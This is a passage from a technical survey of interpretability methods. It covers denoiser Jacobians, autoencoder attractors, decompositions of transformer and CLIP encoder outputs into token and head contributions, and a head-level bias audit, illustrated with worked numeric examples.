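Most of the Jacobian's gains were close to zero. For the remaining gains, the input and output directions nearly coincided, so the network roughly projected the noisy picture onto a small subspace. This subspace contained almost all of the clean picture. Its effective dimension (the sum of the squared gains) fell roughly in inverse proportion to the noise level. Mohan and colleagues warn that this analysis is very local, because the Jacobian changes whenever a ReLU switches on or off.

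The analysis is also of little use for understanding encoders. The main network in these experiments is a chain of 20 convolutional layers that never reduces the size of the picture, so it has no code in the usual sense. A network with an encoder and a decoder gave similar results, so the Jacobian seems to depend more on the denoising task than on whether the network is split into those two parts.

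### Which directions survive

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, studied the directions that a denoiser keeps. If the Jacobian is symmetric, which is approximately true of these networks, a bias-free denoiser computes

f(y) = Σₖ λₖ(y) ⟨y, eₖ(y)⟩ eₖ(y)

It splits the noisy picture y into components along perpendicular directions eₖ, multiplies each by a shrinkage factor λₖ, and adds the results. The directions are fixed in the two-pixel example, but in a trained network both the directions and the factors depend on the picture.

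The factors can be interpreted precisely for an ideal denoiser, which outputs the average of all the clean pictures that could have produced y. Its Jacobian is the covariance of those pictures divided by the noise variance. A factor near 0 means that the possible clean pictures barely differ along that direction, so variation in y along it must be noise. A factor near 1 means that knowledge about pictures in general adds almost nothing to what y already shows along that direction. The average squared error is the noise variance times the sum of the factors. In the two-pixel example with noise variance 1, this is 1.4, compared with 2 for the noisy picture before denoising.

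For a denoiser trained on 100,000 photographs of faces, the directions with large factors were wave patterns. They ran along the contours of the face and across its smooth regions, and became finer as the factors fell.

In the same study, Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared denoisers trained on between 1 and 100,000 faces. For each size, they trained two networks on sets with no pictures in common. They then generated a picture from each network by starting from the same random noise and removing it in many small steps. With up to 100 training pictures, each network produced near-copies of its own training pictures. With 1,000, each produced distorted versions of them. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which didn't resemble any picture in either training set.

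This comparison is the evidence that the networks generalised. The factors alone could not have shown this, because small factors are compatible with memorising as well as with generalising. For example, an ideal denoiser for a collection with only one picture would return that picture whatever the input, so all its factors would be zero.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues use the Jacobian to explain why 100,000 pictures are enough. They argue that the architecture and training favour wave patterns that follow contours, and that these suit photographs. To test this, they trained a denoiser on discs that varied only in horizontal position, vertical position, size, disc brightness and background brightness. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep just five directions, but the network also kept wave patterns along the edge of the disc and in the background, which let some noise through. Another network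 denoised faces much less well after the researchers shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way, which destroys contours. So the directions a network keeps reflect partly what it learned from the data and partly what it tends to do with any data.

### The encoder's share in a U-Net

The face denoiser is a U-Net. Its encoder blocks shrink the picture step by step while increasing the number of channels, each of which maps where some pattern occurs. A middle block follows, and then the decoder blocks enlarge the picture. Each encoder block also passes its output directly to the decoder block at the same scale. The chain rule therefore gives the network's derivative as a sum over several routes, and the total doesn't show where the network removes the noise.

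Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, looked for the place in the activations instead. They trained a U-Net on small pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and averaged each channel over all positions. They then used the participation ratio to measure how evenly a block's activity was spread over its d channels. This ratio is the square of the sum of the averages, divided by d times the sum of their squares. With four channels, it is 1 if all are equally active and 0.25 if only one is active.

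The ratio rose within the encoder blocks and fell within the middle and decoder blocks. Older denoisers converted a noisy picture into a form where a few large coefficients represent the picture and many small ones represent the noise, then deleted the small ones. By analogy, Kadkhodaie and colleagues conclude that the encoder prepares for denoising by extracting a hierarchy of image structures, and that noise removal starts in the middle block.

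A falling ratio shows that activity became concentrated in fewer channels, but not that the silenced channels carried noise. The pattern of averages changed least with the noise level in the middle block, which gives that idea some further support.

Many of the 512 channels in the middle block responded to most pictures, while others were specialised for content such as dog faces, regular lattices or a bird on a branch. To see what the averages contain, Kadkhodaie and colleagues generated new pictures with the same averages as a target picture. At each step they measured the mismatch in the middle block and used its gradient to adjust the picture. They computed this gradient through only the encoder and middle block, so unlike the Jacobian of the whole denoiser, it describes the first half of the network.

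The new pictures shared the target's overall layout and kinds of detail, but the details appeared in different places. When the researchers grouped ImageNet pictures by their averages, the groups often cut across object categories. Dogs, for instance, fell into groups by pose rather than breed.

### A denoiser whose Jacobian splits exactly

In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026) built a denoiser in which the encoder's contribution is explicit. It uses sparse coding, which represents a picture as a weighted sum of a few features from a learned dictionary Φ. The decoder multiplies the feature strengths z by Φ. The encoder finds z by repeatedly updating all the strengths until they settle. In ordinary sparse coding, features affect each other only if they overlap in the picture. Yun and colleagues added a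 learned matrix M that lets any two features strengthen or weaken each other.

The Jacobian of this denoiser is

J = Φ J_z Φᵀ

Φᵀ measures how much a change in the picture resembles each feature, J_z gives the resulting change in the feature strengths, and Φ turns that change back into pixels. The encoder's Jacobian is J_zΦᵀ. J_z is zero for inactive features. For active features, it is the inverse of W = ΦᵀΦ + cM, where c increases with the noise level.

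Suppose two active features are edge segments on the same line, and their part of W has the rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). The negative entries mean that the segments strengthen each other. The inverse has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), so one unit of new evidence for the first segment raises its strength by 0.75 and the second's by 0.25. Equal changes in the evidence for both segments change their strengths by the full amount, while equal and opposite changes are halved. If the second segment is inactive, the same unit of evidence for the first raises the first's strength by 0.67 and leaves the second's unchanged.

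In the trained model, M linked separate edge segments that lay roughly along the same line. The leading directions of the whole Jacobian followed contours and bridged gaps in them. The Jacobian of a U-Net had similar leading directions, and a U-Net with the same number of parameters as the trained model denoised about equally well.

After the model was trained on faces, over 30% of its features had almost empty dictionary entries, so they added practically nothing to the output image. Yet removing their interactions with the other features made denoising much worse, especially at high noise levels. These features matter to the encoder's calculation even though the decoder barely uses them, so studying the decoder alone would have missed them.

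Yun and colleagues suggest that standard denoisers probably perform the same kind of computation. Similar Jacobians are weak evidence for this, because different combinations of encoder and decoder can have the same product. Their feature-level pictures of the leading directions are also approximate, because they were made by applying Φᵀ to the pixel directions, which is exact only if ΦᵀΦ is a multiple of the identity matrix.

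### Repeated encoding and decoding

An autoencoder's output has the same form as its input, so one can feed the output back in repeatedly. The outputs may then approach a single point. For example, starting from 10, the map z → 0.5z + 1 gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, approaching 2. The number 2 is a fixed point, because the map returns it unchanged. It is also an attractor, because all starting points near it lead to it. The map is a contraction, because it brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor, here one half.

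A fixed point is not always an attractor. The map z → 2z − 2 also returns 2 unchanged, but starting from 3, it gives 4, 6 and 10, moving further from 2. The two maps behave differently because the first has a slope of 0.5 and the second has a slope of 2. For a map with many inputs and outputs, a fixed point is an attractor if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian at that point is below 1 in absolute value.

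The slope of the loop depends on both the decoder and the encoder, so it doesn't determine how sensitive the encoder is on its own. The decoder 2z followed by the encoder 0.25x + 1 gives z → 0.5z + 1. The decoder 0.5z followed by the encoder x + 1 gives the same map, although this encoder is four times as sensitive to its input as the first.

The loop can start from a picture, by encoding and then decoding, or from a code, by decoding and then encoding. *Geometry and Generalization* (Agarwala, Dees and colleagues, 2021) proves that the Jacobians of these two loops have the same nonzero eigenvalues if the autoencoder reconstructs the picture exactly. The two sets of eigenvalues were still close in the paper's autoencoders for handwritten digits, which reconstructed only approximately. So starting the loop from the code doesn't isolate the encoder.

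Agarwala and colleagues also describe the ideal case, in which the pictures lie on a smooth surface with as many dimensions as the code has numbers. A perfect autoencoder would have eigenvalues of 1 along the surface and 0 in all other directions. Every picture on the surface would be a fixed point, but none would be an attractor, because a small step along the surface leads to another fixed point. Isolated attractors are therefore a sign that the autoencoder falls short of this ideal.

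A penalty on large weights can create an attractor. The two-pixel autoencoder with λ = 2 returned only 7/9 of the main component on each pass, so repeated passes move every picture towards the average picture, which need not be in the training set.

To encourage contraction, Rifai and colleagues' 2011 contractive autoencoder adds the encoder's squared derivatives to the training loss. Because this penalty applies only to the encoder, training can reduce it by shrinking the code and enlarging the decoder's weights to match, unless the encoder and decoder share their weights. Alain and Bengio later connected denoising with a version that penalises the derivatives of the whole autoencoder.

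### Training pictures as attractors

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, found attractors without any such penalty. They trained overparameterised autoencoders, which have far more weights than they need to fit their training pictures, until the reconstruction error was below 10⁻⁸. Every training picture was then practically a fixed point.

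In a network with 10 layers of 1,024 neurons trained on 500 ImageNet pictures, the researchers checked the eigenvalues at each picture and confirmed that all 500 were also attractors. Passing a corrupted copy of a training picture through the network repeatedly often restored the original. The researchers also started from 40,000 new pictures and 20,000 images of pure noise, and never found an attractor outside the training set. Network size also affected storage. Out of 100 handwritten digits, a network of width 512 stored 99 as attractors at depth 31 and none at depth 1.

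They also analysed training on a single example x of length 1. The network has one hidden layer of k neurons with activation function φ. Its starting weights already point along x and are equal for all neurons, and training preserves both properties. Each neuron therefore has the same input weight v and output weight u along x. After training, kuφ(v) = 1, so the network reproduces x exactly, and the only eigenvalue at x that can differ from zero is

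λ = φ′(v)v / φ(v)

With two sigmoid neurons and all weights starting at 1, training ends at v ≈ 0.929 and u ≈ 0.697. The eigenvalue is 0.263, which is less than 1, so x is an attractor. The chain rule separates the encoder's and decoder's contributions to this eigenvalue. A small step along x changes each hidden activation by 0.189 times the step's length, and the decoder multiplies each change by 0.697 and adds the two results.

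Exact reconstruction alone doesn't make x an attractor. With v = −2 and u ≈ 4.19, the same network still reproduces x, but the eigenvalue is −1.76, so nearby points move away. For a ReLU with positive v, the eigenvalue is exactly 1, and the network returns nearby multiples of x unchanged. Under the formula, x is therefore an attractor only for some combinations of activation function, starting weights and width. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conclude that attractors come from the particular solutions that training selects. For networks trained on several examples, they have experiments but no proof.

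### The latent vector field

Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, looked for attractors in more ordinary autoencoders. They start the loop from a code z, and each pass applies the decoder D and then the encoder E, giving f(z) = E(D(z)). The difference f(z) − z is an arrow from z to where the next pass will move it. The arrows at all the codes form the latent vector field. An analyst can follow them to an attractor and decode it into a picture.

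They trained 30 convolutional autoencoders on three standard collections of small images, with bottlenecks from 2 to 512 numbers. For each network, they measured a "memorisation coefficient", the cosine similarity between the decoded attractors and the nearest training pictures. Both the coefficient and the error on new pictures were high for bottlenecks of 2 to 16 and lower for wide ones. The narrow networks have too little capacity and return a limited range of pictures, whereas in ordinary overfitting a network has too much capacity for its data. In a separate experiment with a bottleneck of 128, reducing the number of training pictures also raised the coefficient, as ordinary overfitting would.

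Training produced a similar change. An autoencoder for handwritten digits with a bottleneck of 128 began with one attractor and then gained more, while its memorisation coefficient and its error on new digits both fell.

"Memorisation" is a looser term here than in the earlier work by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who counted a picture as recovered only if the error was below 10⁻⁷. A blurred, typical digit could have a high cosine similarity to some training digit without being a copy of it. When the network has only one attractor, a high coefficient can't mean it has stored many digits.

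Fumero and colleagues also relate the arrows to the density of the codes, which is high where codes are common. For an ideal denoiser there is an exact relation, since its output minus its input equals the noise variance times the gradient of the log-density of noisy pictures. This gradient, called the score, points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Their theorem extends the idea to the latent vector field under several assumptions:

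- The density of the codes is smooth, with continuous first and second derivatives of its logarithm.
- A convex region contains all the fixed points, and throughout it the largest gain of the loop's Jacobian stays below some constant less than 1.
- Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the loop's squared derivatives, and the codes end up concentrated on the fixed points.

Ordinary training has no such penalty, although Fumero and colleagues argue that narrow bottlenecks, weight penalties and added noise have a similar effect. The second assumption is restrictive because a contraction of a convex region into itself has exactly one fixed point, so the theorem can't describe a network with many attractors all at once. In the informal version of the theorem, the arrows are locally proportional to the score, but the proof shows only that they point towards higher density,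 not necessarily in the direction where density rises fastest.

They then studied large pretrained models. They computed 4,096 attractors of the autoencoder in the image generator Stable Diffusion, starting from random noise, and used them as building blocks to approximate the codes of real pictures. The pictures came from six collections, including medical and satellite images. The attractors gave lower errors than the same number of random perpendicular directions, so they contain some information about pictures, but random directions are an easy baseline to beat. The decoded attractors looked like textures and geometric patterns rather than stored photographs.

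Another test used ViT-MAE, a transformer autoencoder trained to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet pictures. Fumero and colleagues scored each new picture by how far its path through the vector field stayed from the attractors of 2,000 training pictures. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet pictures, this score wrongly accepted 26 to 30% of the pictures from four other collections. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard score based on the codes alone, wrongly accepted 31 to 88%. The two scores did nearly the same on a collection of plants and animals (30% against 31%). The paths are useful for detecting unfamiliar pictures, but a distance to known attractors could work well even if the arrows didn't follow the density.

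Many widely used encoders have no decoder, so they have no loop to study. For two of them, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, Fumero and colleagues used decoders that another group had trained on the frozen encoders. They ran 500 ImageNet pictures through each loop for 300 passes. The steps between successive codes shrank at first and levelled off after about 150 passes, so the codes may have reached a region of near-fixed points, or they may still have been converging very slowly. A different decoder would produce a different vector field for the same encoder.

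## Which tokens, heads and layers build a transformer encoder's output?

The derivatives of a whole autoencoder mix the encoder's work with the decoder's. Researchers can take a transformer encoder apart more directly, because each of its blocks adds a vector to the residual stream. For any one token, the final vector is

x = e + Σₗ (aₗ + mₗ)

where e is the token's starting vector, aₗ is what the attention block in layer l added, and mₗ is what the feed-forward block added.

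An analyst can carry this sum through a layer normalisation by subtracting each piece's own mean and dividing every piece by the standard deviation of the whole vector. For example, the vector (1, 3, 5, 7) has a standard deviation of 2.24. If one block contributed (1, 1, 1, 5) and another (0, 2, 4, 2), the pieces become (−0.45, −0.45, −0.45, 1.34) and (−0.89, 0, 0.89, 0), which add up to the normalised vector (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). Dividing each piece by its own standard deviation would give a different total.

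Every attention head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so an analyst can split the attention terms further and break down the final vector by input token or by head and layer.

### Attention weights and vector lengths

The attention block adds this vector to token i:

Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(xⱼ)

Here αʰᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j in head h, and fʰ(xⱼ) is token j's value multiplied by that head's part of the output matrix. The size of a token's contribution depends on both, though many early studies measured a token's importance by the weight alone. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5, which is more than five times as long.

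Kobayashi and colleagues made this argument in 2020, as *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) recounts, and proposed adding up the weighted vectors from all heads and measuring the length of the result. A year later they extended the measure to include the residual addition and the normalisation after attention. By this measure, each token's output vector comes mostly from its own input vector, and attention mixes in relatively little from other tokens.

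Researchers can check such measures on translation, because people can mark which source word each translated word corresponds to. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much a decoder draws on each encoder vector. Measurements based on attention weights had an alignment error rate of 47.7%, and those based on vector lengths had a rate of 41.4%. The test is imperfect because a model may draw on words that a person wouldn't mark.

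### Tracing the output back to the input tokens

After the first layer, the vector at each position already mixes several tokens, so the analyst also has to combine the layers. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, does this by multiplying the layers' tables of weights. Suppose that after one layer, the original "river" token makes up 0.1 of the vector at "bank" and 0.8 of the vector at "river". If the next layer takes 0.6 of the new "bank" vector from the old "bank" vector and 0.4 from the "river" vector, the original "river" token makes up 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38 of the new vector. The original method used attention weights and assumed that attention and the residual addition always contribute half each.

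GlobEnc keeps the multiplication but fills the tables with vector lengths. It also includes each layer's second residual addition and normalisation, but omits the output of the feed-forward block, whose nonlinear function doesn't split into a sum over tokens. To test it, Modarressi and colleagues used GlobEnc to rank the tokens in film-review sentences by their importance to a BERT model trained to judge sentiment. They compared each ranking with a gradient-based one, calculated by multiplying each token's vector by the derivatives of the model's score.

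| What the measure includes | Average rank correlation with gradients |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 |
| Vector lengths and the first residual addition | 0.73 |
| The same and the first normalisation | −0.21 |
| The same and the second residual addition and normalisation (GlobEnc) | 0.77 |

The sudden drop in the fourth row occurs because the first normalisation gives extreme weights to a few coordinates. The second normalisation gives the same coordinates extreme weights in the opposite direction, so the two partly cancel. A measure that includes only one of them is badly distorted.

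Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, argue that length is the wrong measure, because it ignores direction and because a few very large coordinates can dominate it. Their method, ALTI, measures how close each token's vector Tⱼ comes to the attention block's output y. It gives token j a score of

max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − Tⱼ‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, and then divides the scores by their total. For example, let three tokens contribute (3, 0), (1, 4) and (0, −2), which add up to (4, 2). The second vector is the longest, but the third cancels half of its larger coordinate. The scores are 3, 1 and 0, so ALTI assigns 75% of the output to the first token, 25% to the second and nothing to the third. By length, the shares would be 33%, 45% and 22%.

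ALTI then combines the layers as rollout does. Ferrando and colleagues tested it by deleting the highest-ranked tokens and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On film reviews, the average fall in BERT was 0.317 for ALTI, 0.223 for the best gradient method, 0.174 for GlobEnc and 0.074 for the original rollout. Most of the improvement comes from using closeness to the output, because the fall was 0.300 with Euclidean distance instead of absolute values, compared with 0.134 for Euclidean length.

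Adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference, although GlobEnc depends on it. The extreme coordinates probably explain this. GlobEnc uses Euclidean length, which squares every coordinate, so it needs the second normalisation to undo the inflation caused by the first, whereas ALTI doesn't square the coordinates. The two papers also used different tests, and a correlation with gradients only shows that two methods agree.

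Estimates of how much a token's vector keeps of its own input also depend on the measure. Ferrando and colleagues applied ALTI to the encoders of two translation models. In the last layer, 41% of each vector came from the input token at the same position in a six-layer model, and over 47% in a twelve-layer multilingual one. An earlier gradient-based study of an encoder had put the average at around 10%.

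### Carrying vectors through every layer

Rollout reduces each vector to a single number before moving to the next layer, so it can credit tokens whose contribution the next layer ignores. Suppose the vector at one position is (1, 1), the sum of (1, 0) from "river" and (0, 1) from "the". The two parts have equal lengths, so rollout credits each token with half. If the next layer uses only the first coordinate, everything it passes on comes from "river", but rollout still splits the credit equally.

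*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by carrying a separate vector for each input token through the encoder. At each attention block, it applies the model's own attention weights and matrices to every token's vector. It divides each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute dot product between the bias and each token's vector, which is a convention with no deeper justification.

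In the feed-forward block, DecompX replaces the activation function f with multiplication by f(x)/x, the ratio of its output to its input. For GELU, this ratio is the frozen gate. If a neuron's weighted sum is 1, made up of 3 from "river" and −2 from "the", GELU outputs 0.84, so the ratio is also 0.84. DecompX multiplies both parts by this ratio to get 2.52 and −1.68, which add up to GELU's output of 0.84.

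The shares add up exactly to the neuron's output, but the output could be divided in other ways. Without "the", the sum would have been 3 and the neuron's output almost 3, not 2.52. The problem is worse in a ReLU network when the parts are 3 and −4. The neuron outputs 0, so both tokens get a share of 0, even though the −4 switched the neuron off.

DecompX finally passes the vectors through the classifier on top of the encoder, so each token gets a positive or negative score for every class. GlobEnc and ALTI stop at the encoder's last vector and measure only how much of it came from each token. Modarressi and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks by masking increasing shares of the highest-ranked tokens in BERT's input. The table gives BERT's accuracy averaged over these shares, so a lower number means a better ranking. Integrated gradients, the best gradient method in the comparison,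 averages the derivatives along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

| Method | Film reviews | Inference between two sentences | Matching questions to answers | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 67.1% | 48.1% | 64.9% | 47.7% |
| ALTI | 57.7% | 45.9% | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 64.5% | 40.8% | 61.1% | 45.2% |
| DecompX | 40.8% | 32.6% | 57.5% | 38.7% |

ALTI beat integrated gradients on two tasks and lost on the other two, which both involve pairs of texts. DecompX did best on all four. When the researchers kept only the top 10% of tokens in the film reviews, accuracy fell by 2.64% from 92.89% with DecompX, compared with 7.34% for the next best vector-based method.

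Much of this advantage comes from the classifier. Leaving it out of DecompX hurt the rankings more than leaving out the feed-forward blocks, while leaving out the biases made little difference. The table therefore overstates how much better DecompX describes the encoder itself. DecompX still did better than GlobEnc in a fairer comparison that leaves out the classifier, the feed-forward blocks and the biases, and tests only whether carrying vectors works better than multiplying tables.

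### Heads and layers in CLIP's image encoder

Splitting the encoder's output by component has been most productive in CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder are trained so that the codes for a picture and its caption point in similar directions. To classify a picture, you compare its code with the codes for sentences such as "An image of a Chihuahua" and pick the closest.

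Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, studied versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer. Its tokens are patches of the picture plus an extra class token, whose final vector provides the code. A matrix P maps this vector into the space shared with text. For a picture I, the code is

M(I) = Pz + Σₗ Paₗ + Σₗ Pmₗ

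where z, aₗ and mₗ are the class token's starting vector and what each block added to it. The attention term for each layer is a sum over heads h and tokens i:

Paₗ = Σₕ Σᵢ cᵢₗₕ, where cᵢₗₕ = αᵢˡʰ P Wˡʰ zᵢˡ⁻¹

The matrix Wˡʰ combines the head's value and output matrices, and zᵢˡ⁻¹ is the vector of token i entering the layer. Summing the c vectors over tokens gives one head's contribution, and summing them over heads and layers gives one image position's contribution. For the final normalisation, Gandelsman and colleagues absorb the fixed scale into P and divide the remaining constant equally among the c vectors.

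Mean ablation tests how much a term matters by replacing it with its average over many pictures, which removes its information about the particular picture. Replacing all the feed-forward terms at once lowered ImageNet accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L, and from 70.22% to 67.04% in the smaller ViT-B. Replacing the attention terms of every layer except the last four also had little effect, but replacing those of the last four lowered accuracy drastically.

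Because each head's contribution lies in the same space as text, the researchers could label it with words. Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts with the head's outputs for many pictures and 3,498 descriptions, which they had generated with ChatGPT. It works as follows:

1. Take the dot product of every description's code with every output, and choose the description whose dot products vary most across pictures.
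2. Subtract the chosen direction from all the outputs and from the remaining descriptions.
3. Repeat until there are enough descriptions.

Suppose a head's outputs for four pictures are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and three descriptions have the codes (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The variances of the outputs along these codes are 9, 6.12 and 1, so the algorithm picks (1, 0). It then subtracts the component along (1, 0) from the other two codes, which leaves (0, 0.6) and (0, 1), with variances of 0.36 and 1. The algorithm now picks (0, 1), even though (0.8, 0.6) had a much higher variance at first, because the first choice already accounted for most of that variance.

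Some heads in ViT-L got consistent labels. The top three for one head were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Other heads specialised in colours, letters, animals, the number of objects or the photograph's location. But many had no clear theme, such as one labelled with a pin, a thimble, a bookmark, a picture taken in Rwanda and a pen. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that the list may lack the right description, or that some heads have a clear role only in combination with others.

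Keeping only 60 descriptions for each of the 64 heads in the last four layers, and replacing everything else with averages, still gave 72.77% accuracy. Common English words and random directions gave lower accuracy at every number of descriptions. The descriptions therefore cover most of what these heads contribute to classification, though this doesn't prove that a head's top few descriptions capture its role correctly.

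Gandelsman and colleagues tested these roles more directly on the Waterbirds dataset, which contains photographs of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Classifiers often rely on the background to identify the bird. The researchers mean-ablated the heads whose labels concerned places, and ViT-L's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Ablating ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five trials, so part of the gain doesn't depend on choosing the right heads. In the largest model, ViT-H, ablating the place heads raised accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

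They also used the split by position to map where a picture matches a description. These maps separated objects from their backgrounds with a pixel accuracy of 75.2%, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method in their comparison. However, the positions are those of the vectors entering the late layers, and each vector may already contain information from other patches. So the maps don't trace information back to the original patches, as DecompX does for words.

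### Other image encoders

Most image encoders have no matching text encoder, so Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, learned a linear map from each component's contribution into CLIP's space. They kept the maps close to rotations so that a property accounting for much of a component's output would still do so after mapping. They also automated the decomposition with a program that starts at the final code and works backwards through the network's recorded calculations, splitting each linear step into its terms until it reaches a nonlinear one.

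The resulting labels are much less reliable than CLIP's own. In DeiT, an encoder trained on ImageNet labels, the researchers compared them with labels from the model's own classifier. On average, 18.5% of a component's top ten labels matched exactly, compared with 8% when the researchers used a single map for all components.

Contributions are not concentrated in the late layers of every encoder. Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced layers' contributions with their averages, starting from the last layer. In CLIP and DINOv2, neither of which was trained on ImageNet, accuracy soon fell to zero. In the four encoders trained on ImageNet, it reached zero only after the contributions of more than half the layers had been replaced. Replacing those of the last four layers barely reduced accuracy in one of these encoders, MaxViT.

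Properties such as colour were also spread over many components, and in the larger models individual components often responded only weakly to any property. The researchers therefore scored each component by how closely its variation along a property followed that of the whole code. Removing the ten components most specific to location raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in all six models, from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO and from 77.7% to 81.4% in MaxViT.

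Some versions of CLIP use a ResNet, an older convolutional design. Its layers also have residual additions, but a ReLU follows each one, so the output isn't a plain sum of the layers' contributions. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) therefore analyses only the end of the network, where an attention layer merges all positions into one code. It splits the code into one contribution for each pairing of a neuron in the last convolutional block with a head in the attention layer.

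They report that keeping one direction per neuron-head pair preserves the full ImageNet accuracy of 70.7%, while keeping one direction per neuron gives 66.9%. The result for pairs follows from their formula. At each position, the head multiplies the neuron's single output number by an attention weight and a fixed row of the head's matrix, so the pair can only output multiples of that row. A neuron's total contribution adds up different rows from different heads, so it need not lie along one direction.

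Their finding that few neuron-head pairs matter is more informative. Accuracy fell by only about 5% when they kept the most important 20% of pairs and replaced the rest with averages. Some pairs were more specific than their neurons, though others still responded to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron responded to butterflies in general, and its pairing with one head responded to clothes with butterflies on them.

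### An audit of bias by head

*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) used the decomposition to look for the source of a known bias. CLIP's ViT-L model assigned 25,416 photographs of people to 42 occupations. The model labelled 78.2% of female doctors and 39.4% of male doctors as nurses.

For each head and occupation, the researchers averaged the head's contributions and compared this average with text codes for the occupation and for gender and age groups. They selected heads that were relevant to the occupation and favoured one group over the others. They then added demographic terms to TextSpan's list of descriptions to check separately what the heads represent.

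Mean ablation of the four heads selected for gender lowered Cramér's V between gender and predicted occupation from 0.381 to 0.362, where 0 means no association and 1 means a complete association. Accuracy rose by 0.42% from a baseline of 64.3%. Ablating random heads from the same layers didn't have this effect. Ablating the heads selected for age had weaker and less consistent effects, which suggests that age bias is spread more widely through the network.

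Removing the heads reduces gender bias by only about 5%, so most of the bias lies elsewhere. The way the heads were selected also favoured a positive result. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds and kept the one that lowered Cramér's V most without reducing accuracy. They ran this search on the same photographs they used for the final measurement. They acknowledge the circularity and cite the random heads as a safeguard, but those heads didn't go through a similar search. They present the ablation as a way to diagnose bias rather than remedy it, because removing a head can also shift the bias towards another group.

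### Effects that pass through later layers

All of these studies of image encoders measure direct contributions, the vectors that a component itself adds to the final sum. They leave out what the component causes later layers to add, which can be larger. In a toy example, the residual stream is a single number that starts at 1. Layer 1 adds twice its input, which makes 3, and layer 2 adds four times its input, which makes 15. Layer 1's direct contribution is 2. Without layer 1, layer 2 would receive 1 and add only 4, for an output of 5. Layer 1 therefore accounts for 10 of the 15, and 8 of that 10 passes through layer 2.

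The same applies to the early layers and feed-forward blocks of CLIP. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of these components with averages, the late heads kept their outputs from the intact network. The small loss of accuracy shows that most of the useful information in the code comes directly from the late heads, but not that the encoder could work without its early layers. It also doesn't explain how a late head comes to respond to triangles.

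Gandelsman and colleagues name this as a limitation, and later work on CLIP has measured the effects that neurons have through later attention heads. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that their program could in principle also return the contribution of one component through another. The number of routes makes this difficult. ViT-L's 384 heads form about 70,000 pairs in different layers, and longer routes are far more numerous.

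DecompX does include indirect routes, since it carries each token's vector through every layer. But like the equivalent linear map, it holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out any effect "river" has on where a later head attends.

### Whether the decompositions matter for behaviour

Mickus, who helped develop the decomposition of BERT into a sum of terms, later questioned how useful such decompositions are. In *Why bother with geometry?* (2023), Mickus and Vázquez decomposed the vectors of translation decoders, so their results test the method but not any encoder. They measured each term's length relative to the whole vector and its cosine similarity to that vector, then checked whether changes in these measures during training correlated with changes in translation quality.

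Cosine similarity often correlated with translation quality when averaged over a whole test set, but the correlation was usually much weaker for individual sentences. It also varied between three models that differed only in their random seed. For the term that collects the biases, it was 0.10 in one model and 0.41 in another. Models trained on the same data sometimes differed as much as models trained on different languages, and two ways of decomposing the same vectors supported different conclusions.

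One reply is that Mickus and Vázquez tested two summary numbers, while the more successful methods use the full vectors. A term's length can be unrelated to translation quality even if the term matters, just as the longest vector in the ALTI example wasn't the largest contributor. Masking words and removing heads are also better tests of whether a decomposition is relevant to the model's behaviour, because researchers change the model's input or output and measure the effect.

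Variation between seeds is harder to dismiss. Ferrando and colleagues applied ALTI to ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, and its token rankings agreed more closely across the models than those of gradient methods. But this does not show that individual heads play the same roles in each model. Gandelsman and colleagues found colour and shape heads in a single trained network, and another training run could divide the work among heads differently.

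## What changes from layer to layer in a transformer encoder?

Splitting an encoder's final vector into contributions shows which blocks produced it, but not what a token's vector contains halfway through the encoder or in what order that information appears. Researchers first studied these questions with probes on BERT.

### The BERT pipeline

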